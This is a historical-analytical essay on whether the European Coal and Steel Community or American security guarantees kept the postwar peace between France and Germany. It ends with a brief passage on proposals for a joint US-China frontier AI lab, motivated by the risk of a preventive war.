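The average risk of war between neighbouring countries gives a rough idea of how surprising the peace between France and Germany is. In the study by Martin and colleagues, neighbours had a 4.46 per cent chance of a conflict in 2000, and about 11 per cent of the conflicts in the main sample were wars. Multiplying the two gives a chance of war of roughly 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, two ordinary neighbours would have a 78 per cent chance of going fifty years without a war, so a peace of that length needs no special explanation.

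But France and Germany fought more often than most neighbours. They went to war three times between 1870 and 1945, about once every twenty-five years. If that rate had continued, they would have had a 13 per cent chance of going fifty years without a war. This calculation is crude because it assumes each year's risk is independent and takes the rate from only three wars. Still, it suggests that something important changed after 1945.

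Growing trade alone is unlikely to explain the peace between France and Germany. If the increase in their trade had lowered their risk of war by 7 per cent, as it lowered the risk of conflict for typical neighbours, their chance of fifty peaceful years would have risen from 13 per cent to 15 per cent. The effect could have been larger for two countries with such closely linked industries, or for an agreement with its own court and executive. The average for typical neighbours doesn't rule that out, but supporters of entanglement would need evidence from France and Germany themselves to show it.

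Statistics cannot show whether the European Coal and Steel Community helped prevent a Franco-German war. Between 1945 and 1952 the Allies occupied and divided Germany, West Germany became a democracy, the Soviet Union became the main enemy of both countries, the United States committed itself to defending Western Europe, and the Community began work. With only one pair of countries and all these changes so close together, no regression can separate their effects. The remaining evidence is the record of what the French and German governments feared and what they asked for before they would agree to anything.

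## The case that American power kept the peace

When Schuman announced his plan, West Germany had no army, and American, British and French troops occupied the country. When the treaty talks nearly failed, American officials helped rescue them. When West Germany began to rearm in 1955, its forces came under NATO, the American-led alliance founded in 1949. Several scholars therefore credit the United States, more than the Community, with the peace between France and Germany.

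### A power that protects each side from the other

The German writer Josef Joffe gave the argument its best-known name in 1984, when he called America Europe's pacifier. The word also means a baby's dummy, and the Cato Institute's *Reaping What We've Sown in Europe* explains the image that way, as a pacifier that makes Europe's recurring trouble go away when it is put in.

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer set out the reasoning behind this case in *Back to the Future* (1990). He starts from the fact that no authority stands above states, so each has to see to its own survival. A government offered a profitable deal will therefore ask whether the other side would gain more, because the other side could turn a larger gain into military strength. On this reasoning, France should have refused any pool that might help German steel more than French steel.

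Mearsheimer gives two reasons why Western European governments stopped worrying about this. First, while the Soviet Union threatened them all, each had an interest in its partners growing stronger, and a quarrel among them would only have helped Moscow. Second, American troops in Germany kept the Germans from attacking anyone, so France could let them recover and even rearm. Mearsheimer compares the United States to a night watchman. It was a security guarantor, meaning a country strong enough to protect each of two rivals against the other.

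If this is right, the trade and common institutions of the 1950s mostly resulted from a peace that the United States had already secured.

Other scholars describe the role of American power somewhat differently. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), puts Germany at the centre of the cold war. In his account, a stable settlement emerged only around 1963, when West Germany had no nuclear weapons and depended on American troops, terms the Soviet Union could live with. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad stressed that Western Europeans wanted the Americans there. Hallenberg, in *Den Transatlantiska länken*, recalls Lundestad's phrase for this, an "empire by invitation".

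### A country that could not attack

In 1950 the French worried about what Germany might do later. The Allies had dissolved the German armed forces in 1945, and the Soviet zone had become a separate state in 1949. The Allied Military Security Board enforced the bans on German arms production. A telegram in State Department (1950) records that Schuman's proposal would not change the Board's work.

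The French still wanted the Board during the treaty talks. In 1951 Monnet's colleague Hirsch explained that the Allied limits on German steel capacity should end once the treaty was ratified, but that the Board's controls over the use of finished steel should remain. The High Authority could count steel but not trace it to the buyer, so that task was to fall to the Board, an Allied body backed by occupation troops. The French were therefore not relying on the pool alone to keep German steel out of weapons.

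Disarmament explains why Germany did not attack France in the early 1950s, but little more. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men, and Hitler openly discarded the limit in 1935. The division of Germany lasted longer, until 1990, but West Germany alone had more people than France and made more steel. After the occupation ended, something else had to restrain West Germany or reassure France.

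### American pressure in the treaty talks

Acheson was wary of the Schuman Plan at first, but Washington soon wanted it badly. The State Department's published records for 1951 cover the subject under the heading *Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification* of the plan. Most of those efforts went into a dispute over the Ruhr's industrial combines, large groups that owned both steelworks and coal mines.

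Leucht (2008), in *Transatlantic policy networks and the formation of core Europe*, follows the dispute through archives in five countries. Law 27, an Allied law of 1950, provided for breaking up the combines. In October Robert Bowie, a Harvard law professor serving as McCloy's general counsel, tried to enforce new regulations that would have split six steel companies at once. Nobody had consulted the German government. On 13 October it demanded an end to the Ruhr Authority and a revision of the Occupation Statute, which set out the powers the Allies had kept. Adenauer threatened to recall his delegation from Paris.

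The conference adjourned on 17 December because the Germans would not accept the treaty's rules on cartels and mergers until the Allies had settled the future of the Ruhr. The next day Monnet urged the Americans to finish breaking up the combines and warned that France would otherwise refuse the treaty. On 19 December French and American officials met in his office and agreed on a common position. They left out the British, who favoured public ownership of the Ruhr's industry. McCloy and Bowie then negotiated with Adenauer's government.

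The hardest question was how much coal a steel company could own. In February 1951 McCloy told Adenauer that the French cared because, when coal was short, Ruhr steelmakers with their own mines could expand while the rest of Europe's steel industry could not. Adenauer replied that industrialists, trade unions and the Social Democratic opposition might together deny him a parliamentary majority for the plan. German editors reprint McCloy's report of this conversation alongside Böker (1951), *Aufzeichnung des Referenten Böker*, a foreign ministry memorandum. They also summarise a letter of 20 February in which Adenauer used Schuman's promise to argue that the Americans should ask for less, telling McCloy that the Schuman Plan would itself prevent an excessive concentration of industrial power and the growth of a German war potential.

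They settled in March. Under the terms Leucht describes, twelve steel companies became twenty-eight, and a steelworks could draw up to 75 per cent of its coal from mines it owned. Steel companies had owned about 56 per cent of the Ruhr's coal industry before 1939 and would now keep about 25 per cent. The central sales agency for Ruhr coal would survive until at least October 1952. Thomas Remington's *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity* (Engelsberg Ideas) gives twenty-four successor companies but the same limit on coal.

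In return, the Americans could offer to lift the Allied limits on German steel. A telegram in State Department (1951) gives their view that the limits should end no later than German ratification of the treaty. On 6 March, as the Ruhr talks neared their end, the Allies also announced the revision of the Occupation Statute that Adenauer had demanded, according to State Department's *Editorial Note*.

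People on all sides noticed the American role. Armand Bérard, the acting French high commissioner, predicted in December 1951 that history would probably also call it the "Schuman-Bowie Plan". McCloy told Bowie that it had been "a close squeeze". Kurt Schumacher, the hostile Social Democratic leader, said in a report that McCloy forwarded in March 1951 that if communism were ever reborn in Germany, the Americans could take credit as its godfather for sponsoring the plan. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* goes furthest, saying that the Community began as a bargain between West Germany and America.

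Leucht thinks it is too simple to treat the United States as an empire. French steelmakers and many German industrialists opposed the rules on competition, and Monnet used American help to get what he would have struggled to get at home. Erhard, the West German economics minister, also relied on American pressure for the anti-cartel law he wanted. Bowie drafted articles for the treaty, but at a Frenchman's request. American power was indispensable in the winter of 1950–51, but Europeans had a large say in how it was used.

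Breaking up the combines cannot have done much to keep the peace. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* judges that the safeguards against them were unnecessary and unenforceable. American pressure did get the treaty signed. If the Community helped to keep the peace, the United States deserves part of the credit for that too, but otherwise this pressure made no difference to the peace.

### An alliance with few troops

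NATO was mostly a promise when Schuman made his proposal. It had no common command, and West Germany was not a member. A week after the proposal, McCloy (1950) reported telling Adenauer about efforts to correct the West's military and economic inferiority to the communist countries. According to Reason's *Standing Guard Over Europe*, the United States had two divisions in Germany, about 100,000 troops, and planned to withdraw them after a German peace treaty. The Senate had approved the alliance 82 to 13, after assurances that the American role would be limited.

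France therefore made its offer before it had a strong alliance to rely on. This is a good objection to the claim that NATO made the offer possible, but a weaker one to the claim that American power did. In May 1950 nobody could yet have protected France and Germany from the Soviet army, but the occupation did protect France from Germany. Germany had no army, so the two American divisions were more than enough to contain it, even without the British and French forces.

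The Korean War, which began in June 1950, led the United States to send some 200,000 more troops to Europe by the end of 1951, bringing the total to 300,000. In September 1950 the United States, Britain and France gave West Germany a security guarantee. Böker, a German diplomat who toured the United States early in 1951, reported that people there did not expect a Soviet attack on West Germany that year, because they thought Moscow knew that under the guarantee an attack would mean immediate war with America.

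The French still could not be sure the Americans would stay. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of American strategy in the early cold war, treats the continued American presence as a failure to pull back. It notes that many scholars have assumed withdrawal was impossible because the Western Europeans were so much weaker than the Soviet Union. But the Europeans prepared for an American departure. In 1954 they formed the Western European Union, a purely European alliance that could have become a single military force if the United States left.

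These doubts matter because French ministers in 1950 were making long-term decisions. Once they gave up the controls on German steel, they could hardly get them back, and American troops might be gone within a few years. The troops could have prevented a war by staying, even if everyone expected them to leave. But a guarantee that the French did not trust does not explain well why they were willing to let German industry grow.

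### How West Germany got its army back

In September 1950 the Americans asked their allies to accept German soldiers. René Pleven, the French prime minister, answered on 24 October with a plan for a European army, in which German units would serve under common institutions, with no separate German army. The plan became the European Defence Community, and in May 1952 the six governments that had signed the coal and steel treaty agreed to create it.

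Washington was lukewarm about the French idea at first. Lincoln Gordon, an adviser on President Truman's staff, told Böker in February 1951 that the Americans had welcomed it but had made clear they much preferred a NATO force. Pleven had meanwhile asked Truman for a long delay because he wanted France to have enough divisions to be the clear leader of the Western land army before any German units appeared.

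Another reason to wait was the danger of a preventive attack, which a state launches because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. The Yugoslav leader Tito warned the Americans that the Soviet Union would respond to German divisions with such an attack, and some American specialists on Russia agreed. Böker thought senior officials did not share this view but took it seriously enough to hesitate.

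The United States soon came round to the European army and lobbied hard for it. In July, McCloy (1951) pressed Adenauer to move quickly and spoke of American disappointment at the lack of progress on both sides of the Rhine. The French grew less sure, and McCloy (1952) observed that they had never fully accepted the implications of their own plan. John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, threatened "an agonizing reappraisal" of the American commitment to Europe if the treaty to create the army failed. *European integration and the Cold War* calls this threat probably the most famous example of American support for European integration. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly nevertheless voted by 319 to 264 to drop the treaty without debating its substance.

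Within two months the governments had agreed on a substitute in Paris. West Germany would join NATO and have its own army, but NATO's supreme commander, an American general, would command its combat forces. West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its soil, and accepted limits on building long-range missiles, bombers and large warships. Inspectors from the Western European Union would check that it complied. Adenauer also promised never to use force to reunify Germany or change its borders, and Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent. The occupation ended in May 1955.

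The strongest evidence for the American explanation is the French Assembly's choice between two ways of rearming Germany. After the coal and steel pool had been running for two years, the Assembly rejected a plan to pool armies on the same model, then accepted a German army inside an alliance led by the United States. French deputies apparently trusted American and British troops more than common European institutions. They had other motives too, since the European army would have absorbed much of the French one, which was then fighting overseas. They also approved the Paris agreements, which allowed a German army in the alliance, only narrowly in December 1954, after first voting down part of the package.

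The agreements protected France in a way that a limit on steel could not. The West German army was built to fight as part of NATO and depended on allied forces for much of what it would need in a war. Any general planning to attack France would have had to prepare in a country full of American, British and French troops. A German government could have withdrawn from NATO's command, as France did in 1966, but the withdrawal would have been public and the allied troops would still have been there.

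### Nuclear weapons

Mearsheimer argues that Europe as a whole stayed at peace because two superpowers dominated the continent, they were roughly equal in military strength, and both had large nuclear arsenals. He says he cannot rank the three causes precisely. Nuclear weapons have the simplest effect. If an attack may lead to the destruction of the attacker's cities, no conquest is worth it, whether or not the attacker would also lose trade.

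Nuclear deterrence explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war, but it explains less well why France and Germany did not. Neither France nor Germany had nuclear weapons before 1960, and the Americans would hardly have bombed West Germany, where they already had an army, to protect France. Until France had a usable bomb of its own, in the 1960s, nuclear weapons affected the two countries mainly by deterring the Soviet Union and by making West Germany dependent on American protection. The French bomb then gave France a direct defence against a German attack, but it cannot explain the peace before that.

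West Germany's dependence on American protection could also have become a danger. Mearsheimer expected that Germany would feel insecure without that protection until it had nuclear weapons, and in 1990 he recommended letting it acquire them if the superpowers left. He admitted that other countries might attack before the German weapons were ready, so he wanted the existing nuclear powers to deter them by extending guarantees. His argument implies that a Europe without an American guarantor would need other guarantors, at least for a time.

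### Whether Soviet power created the Community

Sebastian Rosato, another American political scientist, goes further than Mearsheimer. He argues in *Europe's Troubles* (2011) that the Soviet Union's overwhelming power drove the Western Europeans to build the European Community and to maintain it through the cold war. If he is right, the balance of power produced the Community, so the two should not be weighed against each other as rival causes of the peace.

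Monnet's memorandum of May 1950 supports this view, since it began with the cold war rather than coal. But the Soviet Union threatened all of Western Europe, and only six countries pooled their coal and steel. Britain, Norway and Denmark joined NATO but stayed out of the Community. Fear of Moscow explains why Western European countries wanted to cooperate, but not why six of them gave a High Authority power over their firms when an ordinary alliance was available.

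*European integration and the Cold War* reports that officials in the early records of the European Commission were concerned mainly with tariffs, trade and agricultural policy, not the struggle with the Soviet Union. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials who run a customs union will write about customs whatever reasons governments had for creating it. Other scholars have attacked Rosato's account directly, including Maher, McCourt and colleagues in the journal that had published it. Campbell lists later critiques by Craig Parsons and by Andrew Moravcsik, who explains European integration mainly by economic interests.

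Rosato's claim also implies that the Community should have weakened after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2011 he argued that it had. He said the Europeans had made no real effort to build a political or military union since 1991, and that their economic community had slowly begun to fray. This looked plausible during the euro crisis, when he was writing, but most of the members had given up their national currencies after the Soviet collapse, a greater loss of sovereignty than anything in the coal and steel treaty.

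### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952. In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Mearsheimer's 1990 article lists the war as one of only two conflicts in Europe since 1945 and puts its battle deaths at between 1,500 and 5,000. The American alliance therefore failed to keep two of its own members from clashing.

In 1974 the United States tolerated a fight between two NATO members, or at least did not prevent it. This counts against Mearsheimer's later claim, in the lecture *Why Is Europe Peaceful Today* (2010), that there was little chance of any two members fighting, "simply because the United States would not tolerate it". Ten years earlier, President Johnson had stopped a Turkish invasion of Cyprus by warning that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded. So American influence could restrain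 an ally, but it depended on what a president was willing to threaten.

A defender of the American explanation can reply that the fighting stayed in Cyprus and that France and Germany were in a different position. No large American army stood between Greece and Turkey, and neither country had put its forces under NATO command to the extent that West Germany had. This is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that alliance membership was not enough, and that the troops in Germany and the restrictions on the German army protected France. Greece and Turkey also had no common institutions like the Community's, so the case fits the rival explanation as well. The two pairs of countries differ in too many ways for one clash to decide between the two explanations.

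### After the Soviet Union

The peace between France and Germany outlasted the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. This is strong evidence against the view that only a common enemy held them together, but much weaker evidence against the view that they needed a guarantor, because the Americans stayed. The table shows what was in place at three dates.

| | May 1950 | 1960 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
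| German forces | None | Under NATO command, with arms limits | In NATO, with a treaty limit on their size |
| American troops in Germany | Yes, as occupiers | Yes | Yes, but far fewer |
| Soviet threat | Yes | Yes | No |
| French nuclear weapons | No | First test | Yes |
| The Community | Proposed | Yes | Yes, within the European Union |

American troops are the only safeguard present at all three dates. But the Community also existed at the last two, when Germany had an army and could in principle have attacked, so the table cannot show whether the troops or the Community kept the peace.

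Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that if both superpowers left, Western Europeans would start to view one another with suspicion again. He admitted in 2010 that he had been wrong to expect an American withdrawal. The rest of his prediction therefore remained untested, and he said nobody could know who was right until American troops had gone and NATO had dissolved. He added that no European leader had asked the Americans to leave in the previous twenty years, which at least suggests that governments valued their presence.

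He also denied that the European Union had kept the peace by changing how people saw themselves. In a 2004 survey, only 14 per cent of respondents in both France and Germany called themselves European first or European only. But this test is too strict, because people can see themselves as French or German first and still find a war between the two countries unthinkable. Another 54 per cent of the French and 46 per cent of the Germans said they were European as well as their own nationality. Soon after the cold war, Van Evera gave a different reason for optimism in *Primed for Peace*, arguing that the causes of Europe's earlier wars, such as militarism and extreme nationalism, had largely disappeared, so peace did not depend on the superpowers staying.

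Mearsheimer's test may now be closer. Wertheim argues that American leaders kept their role in Europe after the cold war because they expected the risks to stay very low, an expectation that ended with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In June 2026, *A European Way of War Without the United States*, from the London research institute IISS, described the Trump administration as backing away from Europe and treated European defence without America as a practical military problem. The German Marshall Fund's *President Trump, the U.S. Security Guarantee, and the Future of European Integration* discusses whether doubt about the American security guarantee could cause the European Union to disintegrate.

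If France and Germany began to arm against each other after an American withdrawal, that would strongly support Mearsheimer's argument. Continued peace would be harder to interpret, because American troops could have been essential in 1955 even if they are unnecessary now. Russia would again be a common enemy, France would still have nuclear weapons, and seventy years without a war may have removed the fears that the troops were there to calm.

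## The case that the Community was needed

American troops could keep West Germany from attacking France, but they could not make French ministers welcome a stronger German industry or make the Germans accept limits that applied to no other country. Historians who think the Community was needed therefore argue that American protection removed the near-term danger of war, but the two governments still needed terms on coal and steel that they could defend at home.

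### What protection could not supply

The occupiers had already learned in the Ruhr that they could do little without German consent. Hoerber (2017), in *Revisiting John Gillingham, Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955*, describes how strikes, sabotage, failing machinery and low investment cut the mines' output to an all-time low, until the Americans took over from the British. An army could hold a coalfield, but French steelmakers needed coal from it year after year, which required miners to work and somebody to invest.

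Hoerber writes that Adenauer would never have agreed to a plan that did not treat Germany and France as equals. Adenauer had joined the Ruhr Authority, which controlled only German industry, as a step towards full sovereignty, and the Social Democrats called him the "Chancellor of the Allies" for it. Under the pool, the same High Authority governed mills in Lorraine and Essen, so a German chancellor could accept strict rules without accepting a lower rank than France. The United States could offer West Germany protection, and later a place in NATO, but only France could put French industry under common rules.

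France wanted secure supplies of coke, and its ministers expected scarcity when they had to decide in 1950. Alter and Steinberg conclude that the Community failed because its founders designed it for strong demand and scarce supply, a situation that never arose. That later record can mislead, because insurance against a shortage, which American troops did not offer, can win a government's agreement even if the shortage never comes.

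French agreement was also legally necessary, because West Germany could join NATO only if every member consented. The American solution of 1954 therefore had to pass the French Assembly, which approved it on 30 December by 287 votes to 260. Fourteen deputies changing sides would have defeated it. If four years of dealing with the Germans as equals over coal and steel had won over that many, the Community helped to create the alliance that the rival explanation credits with the peace, but there is little direct evidence that this happened. The Assembly had dropped the European army only four months earlier, so common institutions can't have been very popular there, and some deputies probably voted yes because they feared that the Americans would otherwise arm West Germany without France.

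### An economic peace treaty

The victors of 1945 never concluded a general peace treaty with West Germany. The British economic historian Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that the Schuman Plan served much of the purpose of one. In his account, the French modernisation plan that Monnet ran relied on Ruhr coke to expand French steel, so French planners needed a claim on German resources well before anyone in Paris proposed a federation. At first they sought it through Allied controls. When the Americans and British let German industry recover, pooling coal and steel became the way to rescue the modernisation plan.

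Milward thought this settlement lasted longer than the one of 1919 because it left aside the great questions of war and peace. It tied the two economies together through permanent institutions, where officials could deal with coal and prices case by case. Van der Harst's *History and theory* explains that Milward worked from government archives and found laborious bargaining, mostly over economic issues, between governments that were reluctant to give up sovereignty. That may be a reason to expect such a settlement to last, because a new government will still want the coke even if it lacks its predecessor's enthusiasm.

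Milward later gave security a smaller role. According to the London Review of Books' review of his 1992 book, *The European Rescue of the Nation-State*, he argued that the need to contain Germany was secondary and that governments could have met it by other means. He was writing about the common market of 1957. If his argument also holds for 1950, France and Germany needed the Community to settle their economic quarrel but could have kept the peace in another way.

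The historian John Gillingham rated the Community's economic results low but gave it more credit for the peace. In the chapter titles of *Coal, steel, and the rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955*, he calls the pool a "treaty settlement" and its early years "the success of a failure". He blamed the failure on Monnet's stubbornness as president of the High Authority and on obstruction by heavy industry. He saw the success in the precedent for later integration and in the change in French policy. France and Germany had struggled for thirty years over which of them would dominate heavy industry, and after 1945 France tried to win by holding Germany down. In Hoerber's summary, Gillingham concluded that the pool turned this policy into a real partnership and so eliminated the main reason for conflict in Europe.

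The Community could fail economically and still succeed politically because the treaty itself could end the contest by fixing the terms on which both countries would trade, even if the High Authority it created then did little. Between 1952 and 1956, West German steel output grew almost twice as fast as French output, and France did not try to bring back the old limit. That fits Gillingham's view, though with American coal and American protection, France might have reacted just as calmly without the treaty. Gillingham himself thought that integration could succeed only during the cold war, when France and Germany were no longer at the centre of world politics and the threat of nuclear war made their old feud look small.

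### Whether France had a choice

If circumstances left France no alternative, the Community was a by-product of American and Soviet power, as Rosato argues. In *France Restored* (1998), the American historian William Hitchcock gave France a larger role, arguing that its governments, which many scholars had dismissed as weak, largely shaped the Western Europe that emerged in the 1950s. In his account, French planners gave up trying to keep Germany weak and used common institutions to contain its recovery and secure a leading place for France. They could do this even though they depended on American aid, because Washington wanted a settlement that France would support and had asked the French to propose one.

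The political scientist Craig Parsons examined whether France's position in the world had forced its choice. If it had, French leaders with the same interests and information should have agreed. In *A Certain Idea of Europe* (2003), he found that they split three ways. Some preferred traditional alliances and direct deals with other governments, some wanted loose cooperation among many countries, including Britain, and some wanted supranational institutions even if few countries joined. The parties and ministries were themselves divided, so politicians who had won office on domestic issues could then follow their own ideas about Europe.

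The events of 1950 and 1954 support his view. Georges Bidault, the prime minister in May 1950, belonged to the same party as Schuman, but a month earlier he had called for an Atlantic council. The Socialists split almost evenly over the European army in 1954. France had also tried a looser arrangement first, the Council of Europe. Loth, in *Explaining European Integration*, traces it to a French initiative of summer 1948, meant to provide a lasting framework for including the West Germans. British hesitancy left it too weak for that, and Loth thinks the real novelty of 1950 was Schuman's willingness to start without Britain. He also argues, against Milward, that economic interests cannot explain why similar countries, such as Belgium and Denmark, chose differently.

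Parsons's evidence counts against the claim that American power made the Community inevitable, but it does not show that peace required the Community. It even raises a difficulty for the claim that peace did. If France could have chosen other policies, one of them might also have kept the peace, such as a coal agreement between the French and German governments combined with American protection.

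Creswell and Trachtenberg argue in *France and the German Question, 1945–1955* (2003) that French leaders had largely accepted German recovery before anyone proposed a pool. In September 1945 Bidault, then foreign minister, called the German danger a "convenient myth", apparently because it gave political cover to a policy aimed at the Soviet Union. In February 1948 George Marshall, the American secretary of state, had his ambassador tell the French that their preoccupation with Germany was outmoded. Schuman, then prime minister, agreed. In March 1949 a French official speaking for Schuman urged the Americans to abolish military government in Germany. In September 1950, when the Americans asked for German soldiers, Schuman called the matter "only a question of timing".

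Creswell and Trachtenberg attribute this acceptance to the division of Germany. As long as Soviet forces stayed in the east, American forces would stay in the west and protect France against the Germans as well as the Russians. This is the best evidence that a guarantor alone might have been enough, since ministers had already made up their minds and did not need the pool to persuade them.

But the same documents show that those ministers could say little in public. Bidault told the Americans in 1947 that the average Frenchman could not yet follow him. In September 1950 Schuman told Acheson that only a minority in France appreciated Germany's importance to Western defence, and that any agreement to arm the Germans would have to stay secret for some time. They needed a policy they could announce, and the pool gave them one in May 1950. It let France drop the limits on German steel while putting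 that steel under an authority with French members.

Marshall also said in his message that French security would depend on "the integration of Western Europe, including the western German economy". In 1948 the Americans themselves did not think protection would be enough, although Marshall mainly feared that all of Germany would drift into the Soviet camp.

### The Saar as a test

The Saar dispute gives some idea of how far the Community helped France and West Germany settle a serious quarrel. After the war, France separated the Saar from its occupation zone and joined it to the French economy, under a local government and a French high commissioner, Gilbert Grandval. In 1952 the Saar added roughly a quarter to France's steel output and slightly more than a quarter to its coal output. Europeana's *Franco-German problems* describes relations between Paris and Bonn in spring 1950 as at an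 impasse, with the Saar as the main disagreement.

According to CVCE's *The Saar question*, Adenauer meant to use the coal and steel talks to get the Saar back, but France refused. France then signed the treaty on the Saar's behalf and represented it in the Council of Ministers. On the day of the signing, Adenauer gave Schuman a letter, which CVCE reproduces. He maintained that only a peace treaty or a similar treaty could settle the Saar's final status, and that West Germany's signature did not mean it recognised the current status.

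The quarrel continued after the treaty. Early in 1952 France gave Grandval the title of ambassador, and Adenauer announced that West Germany could not take part in the European army until the two countries had settled the Saar's future. TIME's *The Saar Expensive Tug of War* observed that both nations seemed to forget that the Schuman Plan was supposed to make such squabbles unnecessary.

France and West Germany accepted a European statute for the Saar in October 1954, as part of the Paris agreements that brought West Germany into NATO. The statute would have kept the district autonomous and economically tied to France, but the Saarlanders had to approve it. On 23 October 1955, 67.7 per cent of voters rejected it, on a turnout of almost 97 per cent, and the local government resigned that night.

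Google Arts & Culture's *The road to Germany* points out that this vote did not necessarily end the partly autonomous Saar state. France could have tried to keep the old arrangement. But the historian Rainer Hudemann, quoted in The Local, says that voters understood a no as a vote for Germany and that the French government accepted this. Talks in 1956 then settled what France would get in return. According to CVCE, this included substantial coal deliveries and a German commitment to make the Moselle navigable, which Lorraine's industrialists wanted. The Saar joined West Germany on 1 January 1957.

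France had given up a coalfield and several steelworks, without a fight, to the country it had feared most. The Community probably made this easier, because the Saar's mines and mills would remain in the same common market, under the same High Authority, whichever country governed them. The transfer therefore changed who taxed and policed the district much more than who could buy its coal.

But neither the treaty talks of 1950 and 1951 nor the first year and a half of the common market resolved the dispute over the Saar. The breakthrough came in the negotiations over the German army and NATO. France also insisted on a separate promise of coal, which suggests that it did not trust the common market alone to supply it. The United States and Britain had limited the dispute from the start; CVCE notes that they were quick to stop France from absorbing the Saar more closely.

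The Saar had also returned to Germany peacefully in 1935, when 90 per cent of its voters chose reunification after fifteen years under the League of Nations. Four years later France and Germany were at war. But the Treaty of Versailles had promised the 1935 vote, while no treaty obliged France to return the Saar in 1956. The second handover is therefore better evidence that French policy had changed, though the change could have come from the Community, NATO or the voters.

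### Power first, institutions later

In *Two Stages of Transition from a Region of War to a Region of Peace* (2005), the political scientist Norrin Ripsman tests three kinds of theory against the Franco-German reconciliation: realist theories, which stress power and threats; liberal theories, which stress democracy and institutions; and constructivist theories, which stress ideas and identities. He finds that none of them fully explains it. He concludes that the Soviet threat and active American leadership first pushed the two rivals to cooperate, and that democratic government and common institutions then made the cooperation last.

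Ripsman's account has the advantage of explaining both why the peace began when it did and why it outlasted the Soviet Union. It gives the Community only part of the credit for the second stage, because West German democracy could have sustained the peace even without a High Authority. Ripsman derived the two stages from this case, so the case is not an independent test of them. In *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan likewise holds that quite different political and social processes operate at different stages of a lasting peace. That supports the general idea of stages, but it does not confirm the causes Ripsman assigns to each.

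Patel's *Project Europe*, a critical history of European integration, is more sceptical about the early years. Patel judges that the European Community, by which he means the coal and steel pool and its sister organisations, played "a fairly marginal role in securing peace" in the first two post-war decades and became more significant later. He compares fear of communism to a brace that held Western Europe together from outside, and treats the American guarantee as a defining condition of every move towards integration. But he does not think the cold war explains everything, because if it did, integration would have ended in 1989.

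Gillingham could accept much of this, since his claim is about what the treaty did to French policy at the start. Patel's judgement does more to weaken the idea that the Community kept two hostile countries from fighting in the 1950s. If he is right, its greatest contribution came after those hostilities had faded. Loth gives the example of 1990, when Germany reunified and the four wartime Allies gave up their remaining responsibilities for the country, and its partners made new efforts to bind it through the Community. American troops were still in Germany, so the Community's effect cannot be separated from theirs in this later period either.

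### Four cases

The Community was needed if, without it, France and Germany would have fought or failed to reach a lasting settlement. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but it helps to ask which real cases come closest to each of the four possible combinations, with the Community and a security guarantor each either present or absent.

| | With a security guarantor | Without one |
|---|---|---|
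| With the Community | France and West Germany from 1952: peace | Never occurred |
| Without the Community | France and Germany from 1945 to 1952, with Germany disarmed: peace. Denmark and West Germany from 1955 to 1972: peace | France and Germany from 1919 to 1939: war |

Between the wars, France had neither a guarantor nor a common authority over coal and steel. It sought an American guarantee in 1919, but the United States never ratified the treaty, and a British promise that depended on it lapsed. In January 1923, after Germany fell behind on reparations in coal and timber, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr. The occupation shows how dangerous disputes over coal were when France had no agreed way to press its claims. But Hitler started the war of 1939, and West Germany was a democracy, so the years between the wars cannot show whether a democratic Germany would have needed a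 guarantor, a common authority, or neither.

American protection without the Community was apparently enough to keep peace between Denmark and West Germany. Germany had occupied Denmark from 1940 to 1945, and the two countries shared a frontier with a national minority on each side. Denmark was in NATO but did not join the European Community until 1973. It still accepted West Germany as an ally in 1955, and that year the two governments issued matching declarations on the rights of their minorities. However, Denmark had never competed with Germany for control of heavy industry, and eighteen years of peace between two neighbours, from 1955 to 1973, is not surprising.

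Japan and South Korea have gone much longer under American protection without anything like the Community. They established diplomatic relations only in 1965 and still dispute a group of islands, but they have not fought. The sea between them and the threat from North Korea make the parallel loose. Still, their case suggests that a guarantor can prevent war between former enemies without doing much to reconcile them.

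France and West Germany might have ended up in a similar position. Monnet had expected that without the pool there would be protectionism and cartels, not a German attack on France. With American troops in Germany, an attack would have been very unlikely in the 1950s. The greater risk was that a resentful French Assembly would refuse to let West Germany into NATO. Without an army, Germany would have been less of a threat, but the occupation would have lasted longer and the chancellor would have had little to show his voters for cooperating.

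If the Americans had left Europe in the mid-1950s, the Community's High Authority could not have restrained a rearmed West Germany on its own. The French did not expect it to, and had wanted to keep the Allied checks on finished steel. France would more likely have tried to prevent German rearmament or turned to Britain and the Western European Union for protection.

Argentina and Brazil are perhaps the nearest example elsewhere. In 1991 these old rivals set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants and founded a common market with two of their neighbours, with no American army stationed between them. So common institutions can ease a rivalry without a guarantor's troops present. But Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1852, and neither had recently occupied the other.

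An outside guarantor combined with a common authority is the only arrangement with a long record between France and Germany, and we cannot separate the effects of the two from that record. Historians disagree most about what a guarantor alone would have achieved, and much of that disagreement is about when France accepted German recovery. Creswell and Trachtenberg find that acceptance in private conversations before 1950, while Milward and Gillingham argue that it depended on the bargain over coal and steel. Even with archival evidence of what Schuman and Bidault told the Americans in confidence, we cannot know how the French Assembly would have voted in December 1954 if France had given up its controls on German steel and received no common authority in return.

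## Proposals to put advanced AI under joint control

In 1950 France offered to pool its coal and steel production with that of West Germany, a rival that was about to outgrow it. Several writers now suggest a similar arrangement for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, which the United States and China are competing to build. One of their worries is that the country falling behind might attack before the other's lead becomes decisive.

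### Why the loser of a race might attack

Goldstein and Salib (2025) centre their proposal, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, on the risk that the AI race could provoke a preventive war. They write that the winner could gain unassailable military dominance, and that the loser could be annihilated if war broke out. A government that sees itself losing therefore has a strong incentive to attack while it still can.

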